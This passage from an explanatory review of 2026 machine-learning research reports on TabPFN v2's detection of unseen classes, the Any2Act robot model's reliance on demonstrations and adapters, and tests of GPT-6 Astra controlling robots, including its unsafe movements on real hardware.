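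Confidence may be less useful if the new rows belong to a class missing from the prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested how well TabPFN v2's output distinguished such rows on four datasets. The ROC-AUC was 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.67, so on three datasets the output was little better than guessing.

### A robot trained to follow demonstrations

Any2Act is a robot control model that predicts the robot's next two seconds of movement from camera images, a written instruction and a recorded demonstration. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it on pairs drawn from 1.2 million recordings of 10,000 tasks. Both recordings in a pair show the same task, usually with different objects or positions, so the model had to learn to adapt a demonstration to a new scene.

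They tested its predictions on six new tasks, with five demonstrations of each. The average error in the arm joints was 0.034 radians (about 2 degrees) and ranged only from 0.032 to 0.036 across the demonstrations. With a demonstration of a different task, the error was 0.054 radians, 59 per cent higher. The increase ranged from 21 per cent for stacking and moving crisp canisters on a plate to 168 per cent for putting a lid on a pot.

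Ren and colleagues also tested a real robot with demonstrations that contradicted the instruction, for example by showing a different object or order of steps. Over six tasks with 50 trials each, success fell from 67.3 per cent with correct demonstrations to 23.7 per cent with contradictory ones. On the two tasks where order mattered most, the robot followed the instructed order in only 14 and 32 per cent of trials. The success rate counts only the instructed task, so a robot that copied the wrong demonstration perfectly would also have failed.

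Another test changed who or what gave the demonstration. Software first converted each recording into the robot's own camera views and movements. Small adapters, each trained on 200 pairs of recordings, then corrected for the remaining differences. The table shows average success on 12 tasks, six of which had required extra training of the model.

| Source of the demonstration | Without adapter | With adapter |
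|---|---|---|
| Same type of robot | 65.1% | Not needed |
| Simulation | 31.8% | 59.1% |
| Human video | 32.2% | 57.9% |
| Handheld gripper | 13.1% | 55.1% |
| Astribot S1 robot | 1.5% | 51.0% |
| Spirit Moz1 robot | 1.4% | 48.2% |

Without adapters, demonstrations from other robots were almost useless. The adapters' success shows that these demonstrations contained much of the necessary information, but the model had failed to interpret it. Retraining the whole model on the same 200 pairs was much less effective. With human videos, retraining reduced success on new tasks from 29.3 to 9.3 per cent, while the adapter raised it to 49.3 per cent.

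A person watching the robot would probably notice it pick up the wrong object. The system can also detect some failures itself. If an object slips, the system can return to an earlier part of the demonstration and try again. Disabling this feature lowered success from 65.1 to 54.1 per cent. But the check compares the scene with the demonstration, so it cannot detect that the demonstration itself is wrong.

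### A language model controlling a robot

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, can control a robot without robot-specific fine-tuning. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it camera images and let it choose where to move the robot's hands. They tested it in a simulator on 34 tasks in ten layouts each, first without a demonstration and then with one from another layout of the same task.

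| Condition | Successes out of 340 | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 78 (22.9%) | – | – |
| Images and hand positions | 61 (17.9%) | 31 | 48 |
| Text description | 44 (12.9%) | 18 | 52 |

The demonstrations were correct, but they did not improve overall success. The decline with image demonstrations could be chance, because a split as uneven as 31 to 48 would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if those demonstrations had no effect. For text demonstrations, the corresponding figure is below 0.1 per cent. Both calculations treat the pairs as independent. Each condition had only one attempt per layout, so some of the individual changes probably reflect variation between attempts.

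Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right only in the demonstrated layout. Alternatively, it may have been able to interpret the tasks without a demonstration but lacked the precision to carry them out. Any2Act's training rewarded adapting a demonstration to a new scene, which could explain why demonstrations help it, though the two systems faced different tasks. The Astra experiment compared only performance with and without a demonstration, so it cannot show whether the loss grows gradually as the layouts become less alike.

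The model sometimes corrected itself when it could see the results of its movements. The researchers took eight layouts of a pick-up task that the model had already solved, then altered its images or controls. It succeeded in all eight with the images upside down, six with them mirrored, and four with the direction of every axis reversed. Reversing the axes also changed the permitted ranges in its instructions, which may have given it a clue. It succeeded in three layouts when a random error averaging 10 centimetres disturbed every movement.

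In these tests, the simulator determined whether an attempt had succeeded. On real robots, failures were obvious, but sometimes only after they had caused harm. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment.
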